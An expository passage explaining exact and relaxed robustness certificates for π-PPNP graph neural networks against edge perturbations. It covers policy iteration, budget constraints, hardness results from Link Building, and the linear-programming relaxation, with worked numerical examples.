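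The original PPNP would not allow this treatment. Its symmetric matrix gives a step from $v$ to $u$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$, so a new edge at $u$ also changes a weight in the row of $v$. In π-PPNP, every out-edge of $v$ has the weight $1/d_v$, where $d_v$ is the number of out-edges of $v$. The row of $v$ in $D^{-1}A$ therefore holds the probabilities of a random step from $v$, and only changes to the out-edges of $v$ affect it.

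### Other models that fit the formula

The certificate takes the matrix $H$ as given, wherever it comes from, so Bojchevski and Günnemann cover two older methods by replacing only $H$.

Label propagation spreads the known labels over the graph without using node features. In $H$, each labelled node has a 1 for its class, and all other entries are 0. A node's predicted class is the one with the largest entry in its row of $\Pi H$. This variant has no trained weights, so the certificate holds whether the attacker changes the edges before or after training.

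Feature propagation averages the features over the graph and then applies logistic regression, a linear classifier with trained weights $W$. Its scores are $\Pi XW$, which has the required form with $H=XW$. Bojchevski and Günnemann describe simple graph convolution (SGC), a GCN without ReLUs, as an equivalent model. But the original SGC averages a fixed number of times and never jumps back to the start. For a walk of fixed length, the most damaging out-edge at a node can depend on how many steps remain, while the attacker must choose one graph for all steps. The exactness proof therefore applies to SGC-type models only if they propagate with PageRank.

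This approach does not apply to a GCN, because a ReLU comes between its two averaging steps. In π-PPNP, a visit to node $v$ always contributes $\delta_v$, whatever the route, but in a GCN the effect of $v$ depends on the other nodes in the same average, so no fixed contribution per visit can represent it. For example, if a hidden unit receives $-2$ from one neighbour and $+1$ from another, the ReLU outputs 0 and the second neighbour has no effect. If the first neighbour is removed, the second one does affect the output.

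The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers of Bojchevski and Günnemann's paper saw this as its main limitation. One noted that the theory depends on linear propagation, which GCNs and graph attention networks lack, and another considered the technique very hard to generalise beyond PPNP. The criticism is fair of the exact method, and the later edge certificates for GCNs use different mathematics.

### Choosing edges as a Markov decision process

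A Markov decision process describes a system that moves at random between states. In each state, a decision-maker chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state, and receives a reward. Fercoq and colleagues described the optimisation of web rankings as a Markov decision process, and Bojchevski and Günnemann adapt the idea to certificates. They limit how many of a node's edges change, rather than how many edges it ends up with, as Fercoq and colleagues do.

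| Decision process | Edge attack |
|---|---|
| State | The node where the walker is |
| Action | The set of fragile out-edges to include at that node |
| Transition | With probability $\alpha$, follow a random out-edge; otherwise jump back to the target |
| Reward | $r_v=-\delta_v$, the score difference with its sign reversed |
| Policy | One action for every node, which together make one perturbed graph |

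The average reward per step over an endless walk is the negative of the margin, so the policy with the highest average reward gives the most damaging graph. A node with two fragile edges, to $j$ and to $k$, has four possible actions: include neither, only $j$, only $k$, or both. A node with 2,800 fragile edges has $2^{2800}$ actions before the budget removes some, which is too many to list.

A decision-maker in such a process could choose differently on each visit to a node, whereas the attacker has to fix the graph before the walk begins. But there is always an optimal policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a node, so the extra freedom does not improve the optimum. This policy corresponds to a graph that the attacker could build.

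### Policy iteration, line by line

The algorithm assigns each node $v$ a value $x_v$, the total reward that a walker starting at $v$ can expect before the first jump. The values satisfy

$$x_v=r_v+\alpha\cdot\text{(average of } x_j \text{ over the out-neighbours } j \text{ of } v).$$

The margin of $v$ is $-(1-\alpha)\,x_v$, so a higher value means a lower margin. Policy iteration then repeats a short loop:

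1. Start with any set $\mathcal W$ of fragile edges to flip, such as the empty set.
2. Flip the edges in $\mathcal W$ on the clean graph, and solve the linear system $(I-\alpha D^{-1}A)\,x=r$ for the values.
3. Give every fragile edge the score $$l_{ij}=(1-2A^{G}_{ij})\Big(x_j-\frac{x_i-r_i}{\alpha}\Big),$$ where $A^G$ is the clean adjacency matrix.
4. At each node $v$, select the $b_v$ edges with the highest scores, leaving out any whose score is not positive.
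5. Collect the selected edges of all nodes in a new set $\mathcal W$. If it equals the old one, stop; otherwise return to step 2.

The fraction in step 3 is the average value of the current out-neighbours of $i$, which follows from rearranging the equation for $x_i$. The factor in front is $+1$ if the clean graph lacks the edge and $-1$ if it contains it. Adding an edge therefore scores well if it leads to a node with an above-average value, and removing one scores well if it leads to a node with a below-average value. For an edge already in $\mathcal W$, the score indicates whether to keep the flip.

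The out-edges of all nodes can be chosen at the same time because the choices never conflict. The out-edges of $v$ appear only in the equation for $x_v$. If changing them raises the average in that equation, $x_v$ rises, and so does the value of every node from which the walker can reach $v$ before a jump. No value falls, because the average gives no neighbour a negative weight.

Sorting by score works even though each flip changes the number of edges over which a node averages. If $a$ is the current average at a node, another set $S$ of out-neighbours has a higher average exactly when $\sum_{j\in S}(x_j-a)$ is positive. Each flip changes this sum by its own score, independently of the other flips, so flipping the edges with the $b_v$ largest positive scores gives the largest possible sum. If that sum is zero, no permitted set has a higher average than the current one.

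The best-scoring flip is not always the one that raises the average most, but later rounds correct the choice. Suppose a node has out-neighbours with values 1 and 3, and the attacker may either delete the edge to the first neighbour or add an edge to a node with value 4, but not both. For simplicity, these values stay fixed. The average is 2, so the deletion scores 1 and the addition scores 2. The algorithm chooses the addition, which raises the average to 2.67, although the deletion would have raised it to 3. In the next round, the scores relative to 2.67 are 1.67 for the deletion and 1.33 for the addition, so the algorithm switches to the deletion. At the new average of 3, the deletion scores 2 and the addition scores 1, so the algorithm keeps the deletion.

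Every round that changes the policy improves it, and the number of graphs is finite, so the loop must end at an optimum. Bojchevski and Günnemann state that the number of rounds does not depend on the size of the graph, but the running-time bound in their proof depends on the number of fragile edges, which grows with the graph if the attacker may add edges anywhere. A few rounds were enough in their experiments.

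### A three-node example

In an example with $\alpha=0.5$, three nodes have score differences $\delta=(1,\,1,\,-4.4)$, so nodes 1 and 2 score higher for class $y$ and node 3 scores much higher for class $c$. The fixed edges are 1→2, 2→1 and 3→1. The attacker may add 1→3 and 2→3, with a local budget of one change per node.

On the clean graph, the walker from node 1 never reaches node 3, so the margin of node 1 is 1. Four graphs are possible:

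| Added edges | Time at node 3, starting from node 1 | Margin of node 1 | Margin of node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1→3 | 16.7% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2→3 | 7.7% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Both | 20.0% | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The margin of node 1 is 1 minus 5.4 times the share of time at node 3, so it is negative when that share exceeds 18.5%. Changing either edge alone does not raise the share that far, but changing both does, so node 1 is not robust.

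Policy iteration finds the worst graph without trying all four. The rewards are $r=(-1,-1,4.4)$, and the values on the clean graph are $x=(-2,-2,3.4)$. The score of edge 1→3 is the value of node 3 minus the average value of node 1's out-neighbours, or $3.4-(-2)=5.4$. Edge 2→3 has the same score. The limit is one change per node, so the algorithm selects both edges.

Solving the system again gives $x=(0.16,\,0.16,\,4.48)$. Node 1 now links to nodes 2 and 3, whose average value is 2.32, so the score of 1→3 is $4.48-2.32=2.16$. The score of 2→3 is the same. Both are still positive, so the selection does not change and the algorithm stops after two rounds. Multiplying the values of nodes 1 and 2 by $-(1-\alpha)=-0.5$ gives the margin of −0.08 from the table.

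### One run for all targets

The loop does not depend on the target. The target determines where the walker returns after a jump, but the values $x$ include only the rewards up to that jump. Policy iteration maximizes all these values at once, so the final graph is the worst case for every target, and the final $x$ contains all their worst-case margins.

Each pair of classes needs its own run because the rewards differ between pairs. With $K$ classes, Bojchevski and Günnemann run the algorithm $K\times K$ times to certify all nodes. The runs that compare a class with itself are trivial, which leaves 42 for the seven classes of Cora-ML. Minimising separately for each of the 2,810 nodes in its largest connected component, against each of the six other classes, would take 16,860 runs.

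The three-node example has two classes and needs two runs. The model predicts $c$ for node 3 with a margin of 1.7, so the node's certificate comes from the run that reverses the roles of the classes. In that run, both fragile edges have a score of −5.4, and the algorithm stops without changing anything. Node 3 is robust because adding edges towards it would only strengthen the prediction of $c$.

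Runs can be shared this way only if every target has the same fragile edges and the same budgets. A total limit would also prevent sharing. In the table, if the attacker could add only one edge, the worst choice would be 1→3 for node 1 and 2→3 for node 2.

The shared graph is the worst case for only one pair of classes, so certified accuracy is still a lower bound, even though the result for each node is exact.

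### How strong the attacker is in the experiments

Bojchevski and Günnemann set the local budget of node $v$ to

$$b_v=\max(d_v-11+s,\;0),$$

where $d_v$ is the degree of the node in the clean graph and $s$ is the attack strength. They justify larger budgets for larger degrees by saying that nodes with many neighbours tend to be more robust. Zügner and Günnemann, though, had found nodes of medium degree to be the most robust against feature changes.

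| Attack strength | Degree 3 | Degree 8 | Degree 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=1$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| $s=6$ | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| $s=10$ | 2 | 7 | 14 |

At low strengths, the attacker cannot change the out-edges of most nodes. After preprocessing, Citeseer has 7,336 directed edges among 2,110 nodes, or 3.5 per node on average, while $s=6$ allows changes only at nodes with at least six out-edges. A high certified ratio at such a strength is partly due to how few nodes have out-edges the attacker can change.

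At $s=10$ the budget is $d_v-1$, which allows every node to lose all but one of its edges. In all experiments, however, the attacker cannot delete the edges of a spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that connects all nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann protect the tree so that every node can reach every other on any perturbed graph, which keeps the theory simple. They note that a weaker condition would suffice.

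This guarantee requires the tree to keep its edges in both directions. Every node then has at least one protected out-edge and at most $d_v-1$ that the attacker could delete, so a budget of $d_v-1$ lets the attacker delete every edge outside the tree. On Citeseer, the tree contains 4,218 of the 7,336 directed edges, and the attacker can delete the other 3,118 (43%). On PubMed, the attacker can delete 56%.

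A real attacker is unlikely to delete half of a citation graph to change one prediction, so the certificates at $s=10$ guard against an implausibly strong attacker. But they also assume that the attacker cannot cut the edges of a spanning tree, which is chosen arbitrarily because the graph's edges have no weights. An attacker who could also cut those edges might change the predictions for some of the certified nodes.

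### Results with local budgets

The tested π-PPNP had one hidden layer with 64 units and $\alpha=0.85$. Bojchevski and Günnemann certified all test nodes and averaged the results over five random data splits. The attacker could only remove edges in one scenario, and could also add edges between any two nodes in the other.

Far more nodes were robust when the attacker could only remove edges, as one would expect, since this leaves the attacker far fewer options. Cora-ML has about ten thousand edges in these experiments, but about 7.9 million ordered pairs of nodes. An attacker who can add edges can send the walker directly to the node with the most damaging score, wherever it is, while deleting edges can only redirect the walker among existing neighbours. The pattern was the same on PubMed.

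Models with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. Bojchevski and Günnemann's poster lists 83% for π-PPNP, 82% for feature propagation and 73% for label propagation, apparently as F1 scores, a standard measure of classification quality. Feature propagation had fewer robust nodes than π-PPNP despite its nearly equal score. Label propagation was also clearly less robust, which Bojchevski and Günnemann attribute to its ignoring node features. When a model uses only labels, its prediction for a node is based entirely on which labelled nodes the walker can reach, which depends on the edges.

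Since the certificate is exact, the remaining nodes are provably non-robust, and for each of them the final graph of the relevant run is a successful attack. On Citeseer, certified accuracy stayed close to ordinary accuracy under small budgets and fell gradually as the budgets grew.

Lowering $\alpha$ made many more nodes robust, while accuracy fell by at most 0.5% for any value that Bojchevski and Günnemann tried. A lower $\alpha$ helps because the walker starts at the target and returns there after each jump, so the target's own score always has a weight of at least $1-\alpha$ in the margin. The attacker may be able to redirect the rest, which is 85% of the weight at $\alpha=0.85$ and 50% at $\alpha=0.5$. Bojchevski and Günnemann recommend the lowest value that keeps accuracy acceptable. This advice suits edge attacks, but a lower $\alpha$ also makes predictions depend more on the target's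 own features, which a feature attacker could change.

As with feature attacks on GCNs, nodes surrounded by nodes of their own class were more robust. Using the worst-case margin as a training objective increased the share of certified nodes.

### Running time

With 10,000 fragile edges, the algorithm finished in a few rounds and a few seconds on a machine with 20 processor cores. Bojchevski and Günnemann report similar times on random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes for value iteration, a related algorithm that updates the values step by step. The slowest step of each round is solving the linear system, but this is still quick because most entries of $A$ are zero. The algorithm can then select each node's edges in parallel.

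A complete evaluation takes longer because it repeats the algorithm for every pair of classes and every budget. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023), training a π-PPNP model and certifying it at ten attack strengths took 126 minutes on average. With 42 pairs of classes, this is about 18 seconds per pair and strength, including training.

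### Directed edges and undirected graphs

Each change counts against the budget of the node where the edge starts, so a node's budget does not limit how many new edges point to it. In the three-node example, both additions lead to node 3, and neither uses any of node 3's budget. If every node in a graph may add one edge, a single node can gain an incoming edge from every node that does not yet link to it. This way of counting suits web pages, where anyone can link to a popular site but only its owner can change the links on it.

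The certificate lets the attacker delete $u\to v$ and keep $v\to u$, even when the graph represents friendships or other mutual relations. Such a graph is undirected, so it must contain both edges or neither.

The certificate remains sound for undirected attacks, but its non-robust verdicts may be wrong. Suppose an undirected attacker may change up to $b_v$ edges at each node $v$. Each change flips one outgoing entry at each end, so the resulting graph also respects the directed budgets. A prediction that survives all directed attacks therefore survives all undirected ones.

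However, the certificate is no longer exact, because the worst directed graph may contain one-way edges and so not be a valid attack on an undirected network. In that case, a negative margin does not show whether the node is robust. The share of provably non-robust nodes in the experiments applies to attackers who can change each direction of an edge separately.

### Different costs for adding and deleting

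Adding an edge can be much easier than deleting one: a spammer can follow thousands of accounts but cannot easily make others unfollow a rival. Schuchardt and colleagues extend the certificate to separate costs, $c^+$ for an addition and $c^-$ for a deletion, with the local constraint

$$c^+\cdot(\text{edges added at }v)+c^-\cdot(\text{edges deleted at }v)\le\rho_v .$$

Only the selection step of policy iteration changes. Picking the flips with the highest scores no longer works, because one flip may use up budget that would cover several others. Suppose a node has a budget of 4, an addition uses 4 units and a deletion uses 1. If the best addition scores 5 and the three best deletions score 3, 2 and 1, sorting by score would choose the addition, even though the three deletions use only 3 units and have a total score of 6.

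Choosing the set with the highest total score within a budget is a knapsack problem, which can be hard in general but is easy here because all additions use the same amount of the budget, and so do all deletions. For each number of additions that fits within the budget, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring ones and uses the rest of the budget for the highest-scoring deletions. It then keeps the combination with the highest total. The choice at each node is still independent of the others, so the certificate stays exact for directed edges.

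Schuchardt and colleagues tested the extension on Citeseer and on a graph they call Cora-ML, although its size matches Kipf and Welling's Cora. They used the same budget formula as in 2019. Raising the cost of additions from 1 to 4 almost tripled certified accuracy in some cases, while the same increase for deletions raised it by at most 2.9 percentage points, on Citeseer.

Part of this gain follows from the budgets. At $s=10$, a node needs at least five edges before its budget allows one addition at a cost of 4. The two graphs average only 3.9 and 2.7 directed edges per node, so the attacker cannot add edges at many nodes. The deletion cost had little effect, which means that most of the damage in these tests came from additions, in line with the earlier comparison of the two scenarios.

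The same work also extends the certificate to more graphs without changing the computation. Renumbering a graph's nodes does not change π-PPNP's prediction for any node. A certificate for one perturbed graph therefore holds for every renumbered copy, even though the adjacency matrices may differ in far more entries than the budgets allow.

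## Edge changes on PPNP with a limit on the total: why it is hard and how it is relaxed

In the three-node example, the attacker had to change both edges, 1→3 and 2→3, to alter a prediction. With a budget of one change in total, the worst-case margins are 0.10 for node 1 and 0.17 for node 2, so both nodes are robust. The global budget $B$ excludes attacks that local budgets permit, but it makes the worst case much harder to find because policy iteration no longer applies.

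### Why the nodes' choices no longer separate

Policy iteration chooses the out-edges of each node separately. If the budget allows only one change in total, adding the edge 1→3 rules out adding 2→3. A Markov decision process cannot express this limit, because the actions available in one state cannot depend on the action chosen in another.

Ranking all fragile edges by score and keeping the best $B$ does not work either. On the clean graph, both additions have a score of 5.4, but 1→3 lowers the margin of node 1 by 0.90 and 2→3 lowers it by only 0.42. The score measures how much a change helps the attacker at the node where the edge starts. The damage to a target also depends on how often a walker starting from that target visits this node, so one run is no longer enough for all targets.

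Ranking edge changes by their actual damage to one target also fails, because the damages are not additive. The two additions together lower the margin of node 1 by 1.08, less than the sum of their separate effects, $0.90+0.42=1.32$, because 1→3 diverts some of the walkers that would have reached node 2. The sort that handles a global budget for feature flips on a GCN therefore does not work here.

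The loss from such a ranking can be large. *Link Building* (Olsen, 2009) constructs a graph in which, for large $k$, the $k$ individually best links give a page only about a fourteenth of the PageRank it could get from $k$ well-chosen links. The individually best sources are strong because of a cycle, and adding links from all of them breaks up that cycle.

### Link Building

Olsen's problem comes from search-engine optimisation. The owner of a web page $v$ can obtain $k$ new links from other pages and wants to choose them to maximise the PageRank of $v$. The walker in this problem jumps to a page chosen uniformly at random instead of returning to a fixed starting node.

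Bojchevski and Günnemann show that Link Building is a special case of optimising PageRank under a global budget. In Link Building, the fragile edges are the possible links to $v$, the budget is $B=k$, and the walker receives a reward of 1 at $v$ and 0 elsewhere. Any method that solves the general problem also solves Link Building, so the general problem is at least as hard. They added this argument during peer review, after a reviewer asked whether the global budget makes the problem NP-hard.

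Olsen (2010), in *Maximizing PageRank with New Backlinks*, proved two hardness results for Link Building. The first is that Link Building has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) unless P = NP. An FPTAS is an algorithm that comes within any chosen relative error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, in time polynomial in both the input size and $1/\varepsilon$.

The other result is that Link Building is W[1]-hard with $k$ as the parameter. Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one number in the input, $k$, is small, because an algorithm can solve them in time $f(k)\,n^c$, where the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$. Finding $k$ nodes that touch every edge of a graph is such a problem, and researchers have solved it on large graphs with $k=400$. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard, in this sense, as finding an independent set of $k$ nodes, which is a set with no edge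 between any two nodes. The best algorithm for independent sets that Olsen cites takes time $O(n^{0.792k})$, so the exponent grows with $k$. Most researchers believe no algorithm can avoid such growth.

Olsen's proof turns the problem of finding independent sets into one of choosing links. It starts with an undirected graph $H$ in which every node has the same number of neighbours. Each edge of $H$ becomes two directed links, one each way, and each node also gets many links to a region that the walker can leave only by jumping. Page $v$ lies outside $H$, and the candidate new links run from the nodes of $H$ to $v$.

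All nodes of $H$ then have the same PageRank and the same number of out-links, so they differ as sources only when several of them link to $v$. If two sources are neighbours, a new link from one to $v$ diverts some walkers who would have gone on to the other, so the other's link brings slightly fewer walkers to $v$. With the right number of extra links, every independent set of $k$ sources gives $v$ a higher PageRank than any set of $k$ sources that contains neighbours. The difference is tiny, but it shrinks only polynomially as the graph and $k$ grow, so an FPTAS could detect it in polynomial time and thereby solve an NP-complete problem. Because $k$ is the same in both problems, the reduction also gives W[1]-hardness.

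The construction uses many parallel links between the same two nodes, but the adjacency matrix of π-PPNP can hold only one. Olsen also describes a version with single links. It replaces the region outside $H$ with a group of fully connected nodes and forbids new links from this group to $v$. Leaving those links out of the fragile set puts the same restriction on the attacker in the edge certificate.

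### From Link Building to certificates

Bojchevski and Günnemann prove hardness for the general PageRank problem, which allows any jump rule and any rewards. Certification is a narrower problem because the walker always jumps back to the target, whereas in Link Building it jumps to a random page. The general result therefore does not by itself imply that certification is hard, but a short derivation that adds one node shows that it is.

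Take Olsen's graph, with $n$ nodes, and add a target $t$ that has fixed edges to all of them and no incoming edges. The walker from $t$ is at $t$ only after a jump, which is a share $1-\alpha$ of the time. When it leaves $t$, it lands on a uniformly random node of Olsen's graph and continues from there until the next jump. Its PageRank vector is therefore

$$\Pi_{t,:}=(1-\alpha)\,e_t+\alpha\,\pi^{\mathrm{uni}},$$

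where $e_t$ has a 1 at $t$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi^{\mathrm{uni}}$ is the PageRank vector with uniform jumps, with a zero at $t$.

Next, let the score difference be $\tau-1$ at page $v$ and $\tau$ at every other node, including $t$. A neural network can produce these scores if the features of $v$ differ from those of the other nodes. Since the entries of a PageRank vector sum to one, the margin of $t$ is

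$$m_t=\tau-\alpha\,\pi^{\mathrm{uni}}_v .$$

Finally, let the fragile edges be the possible links from the nodes of $H$ to $v$, and set $B=k$. The target is robust exactly when no choice of up to $k$ links raises the PageRank of $v$ to $\tau/\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha=0.85$ and the attacker can raise the PageRank of $v$ to at most 0.40, the worst-case margin is $\tau-0.34$, so the target is robust for $\tau=0.35$ and non-robust for $\tau=0.33$.

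Olsen's proof gives an explicit lower bound on the PageRank of $v$ for independent sets of $k$ nodes and a smaller upper bound for all other sets of $k$ nodes. If the threshold $\tau/\alpha$ is set between these bounds, $t$ is non-robust exactly when $H$ has an independent set of size $k$. Using fewer than $k$ links does not help the attacker, because a new link to $v$ never lowers its PageRank. Exact certification under a global budget is therefore W[1]-hard with $B$ as the parameter.

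The approximation result does not carry over in the same way. An FPTAS guarantees a small error relative to the optimum, but a certificate depends on the sign of a margin, which may be close to zero even when the PageRank of $v$ is not.

### What the hardness leaves open

W[1]-hardness describes how the worst-case running time grows with $B$, so it does not rule out an exact answer for a small fixed budget. After preprocessing, Cora-ML has 10,138 directed edges. If the attacker may delete any two of them, there are about 51 million pairs to check, which is feasible. With three deletions, there are about 174 billion combinations. If the attacker may also add edges anywhere, there are about 31 trillion ways to make two changes.

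Each check can take little computation, because changing any number of one node's out-edges alters only one row of $D^{-1}A$. A standard formula for updating an inverse then gives the new PageRank values without solving the full linear system again. Olsen derives such a formula for $k$ new links to the same page, which requires solving only a system of $k$ equations. For $k=1$, a randomised method finds the best link in about the time it takes to compute PageRank a few times.

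Many nodes need no search. A global budget only restricts the attacker further, so any node that is robust under the local budgets alone stays robust under both. If a node fails the local test but the worst graph from policy iteration contains at most $B$ changes, that graph is also the worst case under both budgets. Only nodes that fail with more than $B$ changes still need a search. In the three-node example with $B=1$, these include nodes 1 and 2, since the worst graph has two added edges.

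Cruder approximations are still possible without an FPTAS. *An approximation algorithm for the link building problem* (Olsen, Viglas and Zvedeniouk, 2012) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves a PageRank within a constant factor of the maximum. This is useful for promoting a web page but often too coarse for a certificate. If an algorithm guarantees at least half the maximum and reaches a PageRank of 0.25, the true maximum could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.50. This would settle whether $t$ is robust in the construction above only if $\tau/\alpha$ lay outside that range.

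Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Target PageRank*, study a related problem, in which exactly $B$ edges are added so that several nodes reach prescribed PageRank values. They prove that deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete, and that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even keep the total deviation from those values within a constant factor of the minimum. When the nodes can reach the values exactly, the minimum is zero, so an algorithm with such a guarantee would have to find an exact solution.

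Exact solvers are another option. Gupta and colleagues formulate their problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and the budget is a count. The program needs at least one binary variable for every ordered pair of nodes. On a graph with 2,810 nodes and a budget of ten additions, it would have about 32 million binary variables. Gupta and colleagues use heuristics for large graphs, and Olsen uses integer programming only for small graphs and small $k$. Heuristics cannot certify a node, so certifying nodes against larger budgets requires a bound.

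### Turning each fragile edge into a switch

To obtain such a bound, Bojchevski and Günnemann first rebuild the decision process with two actions per fragile edge, then write it as an optimisation problem that counts the changes, and relax that problem to a linear program.

The new process has an auxiliary node $v_{ij}$ for each fragile edge from $i$ to $j$. The walker at $i$ chooses uniformly among the fixed out-edges of $i$ and its auxiliary nodes. The attacker cannot change the number of these options, $d_i$.

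The attacker sets a switch at each auxiliary node:

- **On:** the walker continues to $j$ with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise the walk ends. The auxiliary node gives no reward.
- **Off:** the walker goes back to $i$ with certainty, and the auxiliary node gives a reward of $-r_i$.

The return to $i$ gives the walker the reward $r_i$ a second time, and the $-r_i$ cancels it. The walker then chooses again at $i$, and keeps choosing until it picks an edge that exists. Each existing edge is equally likely to be the one it finally takes, exactly as in the perturbed graph. (The caption of the diagram in the paper has the two actions the wrong way round.)

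At a node with one fixed and two fragile edges, the walker picks each edge with probability 1/3. If one fragile edge is off, picking it returns the walker to the node, where it picks again. The other two edges therefore end up with probability 1/2 each, the same as in a graph where the node has only two out-edges.

The new process has more nodes, but a node with 2,800 fragile edges now requires 2,800 binary choices instead of one choice among $2^{2800}$ sets of edges. The linear program has at most $2N+3F$ variables and constraints for $N$ nodes and $F$ fragile edges. On Cora-ML, this bound is about 36,000 if the attacker can delete any edge, and about 24 million if the attacker can also add edges between any two nodes.

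### Counting the changes

The linear program describes the walk by the traffic at each node. Let $p_i$ be the traffic at node $i$, including the walkers that an "off" switch sends back. Each of the $d_i$ options receives the same amount, $p_i/d_i$. For a fragile edge, this amount splits into traffic through "on" and traffic through "off":

$$p^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}+p^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}=\frac{p_i}{d_i},\qquad p^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij},\,p^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}\ge 0 .$$

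Traffic must also balance. With $[v=t]$ equal to 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, every node $v$ satisfies

$$p_v=(1-\alpha)[v=t]+\alpha\!\!\sum_{i\to v\ \text{fixed}}\!\frac{p_i}{d_i}+\alpha\!\!\sum_{i\to v\ \text{fragile}}\! p^{\mathrm{on}}_{iv}+\!\!\sum_{v\to j\ \text{fragile}}\! p^{\mathrm{off}}_{vj}.$$

The terms on the right are the walkers who start at $v$, those who arrive over fixed edges, those who arrive over fragile edges, and those who bounce back to $v$. Subtracting the bounces from $p_v$ gives the PageRank of $v$ on the perturbed graph. The program minimises the margin,

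$$\sum_v \delta_v\Big(p_v-\sum_{v\to j\ \text{fragile}}p^{\mathrm{off}}_{vj}\Big).$$

To express the budgets, let $c_{ij}$ be the traffic through the changed setting of a fragile edge, which is $p^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}$ if the clean graph lacks the edge and $p^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}$ if it contains the edge. Then $c_{ij}$ equals $p_i/d_i$ if the attacker changes the edge and zero otherwise.

The local budget is then easy to state. All changed edges at node $v$ carry the same traffic, so at most $b_v$ changes means

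$$\sum_j c_{vj}\le b_v\,\frac{p_v}{d_v},$$

which is linear. For the global budget, the program has to add up changes at different nodes, where one change may carry a traffic of 0.2 and another 0.001. The number of changes is the sum of $d_i c_{ij}/p_i$ over all fragile edges, and dividing by the variable $p_i$ makes this expression nonlinear.

Bojchevski and Günnemann introduce two counters per edge, $\beta^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}$ and $\beta^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. They require

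$$p^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}\,\beta^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}=0,\qquad p^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}\,\beta^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}=0 .$$

If any traffic goes through "on", the first equation sets $\beta^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}$ to 0, so $\beta^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}$ must be 1. Traffic through both settings would require both counters to be 0, which is impossible. The counters for the changed settings therefore add up to the number of changes, which the global budget limits to $B$.

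The result is a quadratically constrained linear program, which has a linear objective and some constraints that contain products of two variables. It has the same optimum as the original problem, so it is just as hard to solve. The products make it non-convex, since each switch must be either fully on or fully off.

### One linear constraint in place of the products

The reformulation-linearization technique (RLT) replaces products of variables with linear inequalities that follow from the variables' ranges. It needs an upper bound $\bar p_i$ on the traffic at each node. Since $p^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}$ is at most $\bar p_i/d_i$ and $\beta^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}$ is at most 1,

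$$\Big(\frac{\bar p_i}{d_i}-p^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}\Big)\big(1-\beta^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}\big)\ge 0 .$$

Multiplying out and using $p^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}\beta^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}=0$ gives $p^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}\le(\bar p_i/d_i)\,\beta^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}$, and the same steps work for "off". The other inequalities that the technique generates hold automatically. The counter for a change must therefore be at least $d_i c_{ij}/\bar p_i$, and the counters drop out of the program, leaving a single constraint for the global budget:

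$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{fragile}}\frac{d_i\,c_{ij}}{\bar p_i}\le B .$$

This differs from the exact count only in the denominator, which is now the constant $\bar p_i$. The program is linear, and its minimum is a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

Bojchevski and Günnemann also considered semidefinite programming, another common way to relax products of variables. It places the products in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that is easier to meet when the diagonal entries are large. Here the diagonal entries are squares of variables. Because these squares appear nowhere else in the program, they can be as large as necessary, and the condition never restricts the attacker.

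### How much the relaxation gives away

In the relaxed program, a full change at node $i$ uses $p_i/\bar p_i$ units of budget instead of 1. If the traffic at a node is 0.1 and its upper bound is 0.4, an added edge uses only 0.25 units, so a budget of $B=1$ allows four such edges. The relaxed attacker may also set a switch partly on, although Bojchevski and Günnemann note that there is an optimal solution that does this at no more than one node.

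The three-node example shows the effect. With node 1 as the target, the traffic at nodes 1 and 2 is highest on the clean graph, where both switches are off and send walkers back. The smallest valid upper bounds are therefore the clean values, 1.33 and 0.67. If the attacker adds both edges, the costs are as follows:

| Added edge | Traffic at its starting node | Upper bound | Cost in the relaxed program |
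|---|---|---|---|
| 1→3 | 0.64 | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| 2→3 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Together the two edges use only 0.72 of the budget of one, so the relaxed attacker can change both. The lower bound is −0.08, the same as with no global budget, and node 1 remains undecided although its true worst-case margin is 0.10. The upper bounds cannot be tightened to fix this, because the clean graph attains them.

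In this example, applying the relaxed solution's changes to the graph flips the prediction, but they add two edges, one more than the budget allows. Such a flip proves non-robustness only if the perturbed graph stays within the true budget.

Good upper bounds are essential. Bojchevski and Günnemann propose running policy iteration once for each node $v$, with a reward of 1 at $v$ and 0 elsewhere, under the same local budgets. Each run finds the highest PageRank that $v$ can have. The optimal graph for each run does not depend on the target, so the same $N$ runs can be used for all targets.

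However, the highest PageRank of $v$ is not always a valid bound on $p_v$, because $p_v$ also counts the bounces. Bojchevski and Günnemann's conversion formula gives $p_v$ as the PageRank divided by $1-k_v/d_v$, where $k_v$ is the number of fragile edges at $v$ that are off. Their description of the bounds leaves out this factor.

For example, suppose that $t$ links to $u$ and $w$, that both link back to $t$, that $\alpha=0.5$, and that the attacker can only delete $t\to w$. The PageRank of $t$ is 2/3 with or without this edge. After the deletion, one of the two options at $t$ is off, so the traffic $p_t$ is 4/3. If 2/3 were the upper bound on $p_t$, this single deletion would count as two, and the program would exclude an attack that a budget of one allows, so the certificate could be false. Dividing the highest PageRank by the smallest value that $1-k_v/d_v$ can take under the local budget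 gives a valid bound.

The drawback of the correction is that a deletion can count for less than one unit of the budget. Consider a node with five out-edges, of which the attacker can delete three. After one deletion, its traffic is 1.25 times its PageRank, but the upper bound has to allow for three deletions and is 2.5 times the highest PageRank the node can have. The deletion therefore counts for at most half a unit, even if the PageRank is at that maximum.

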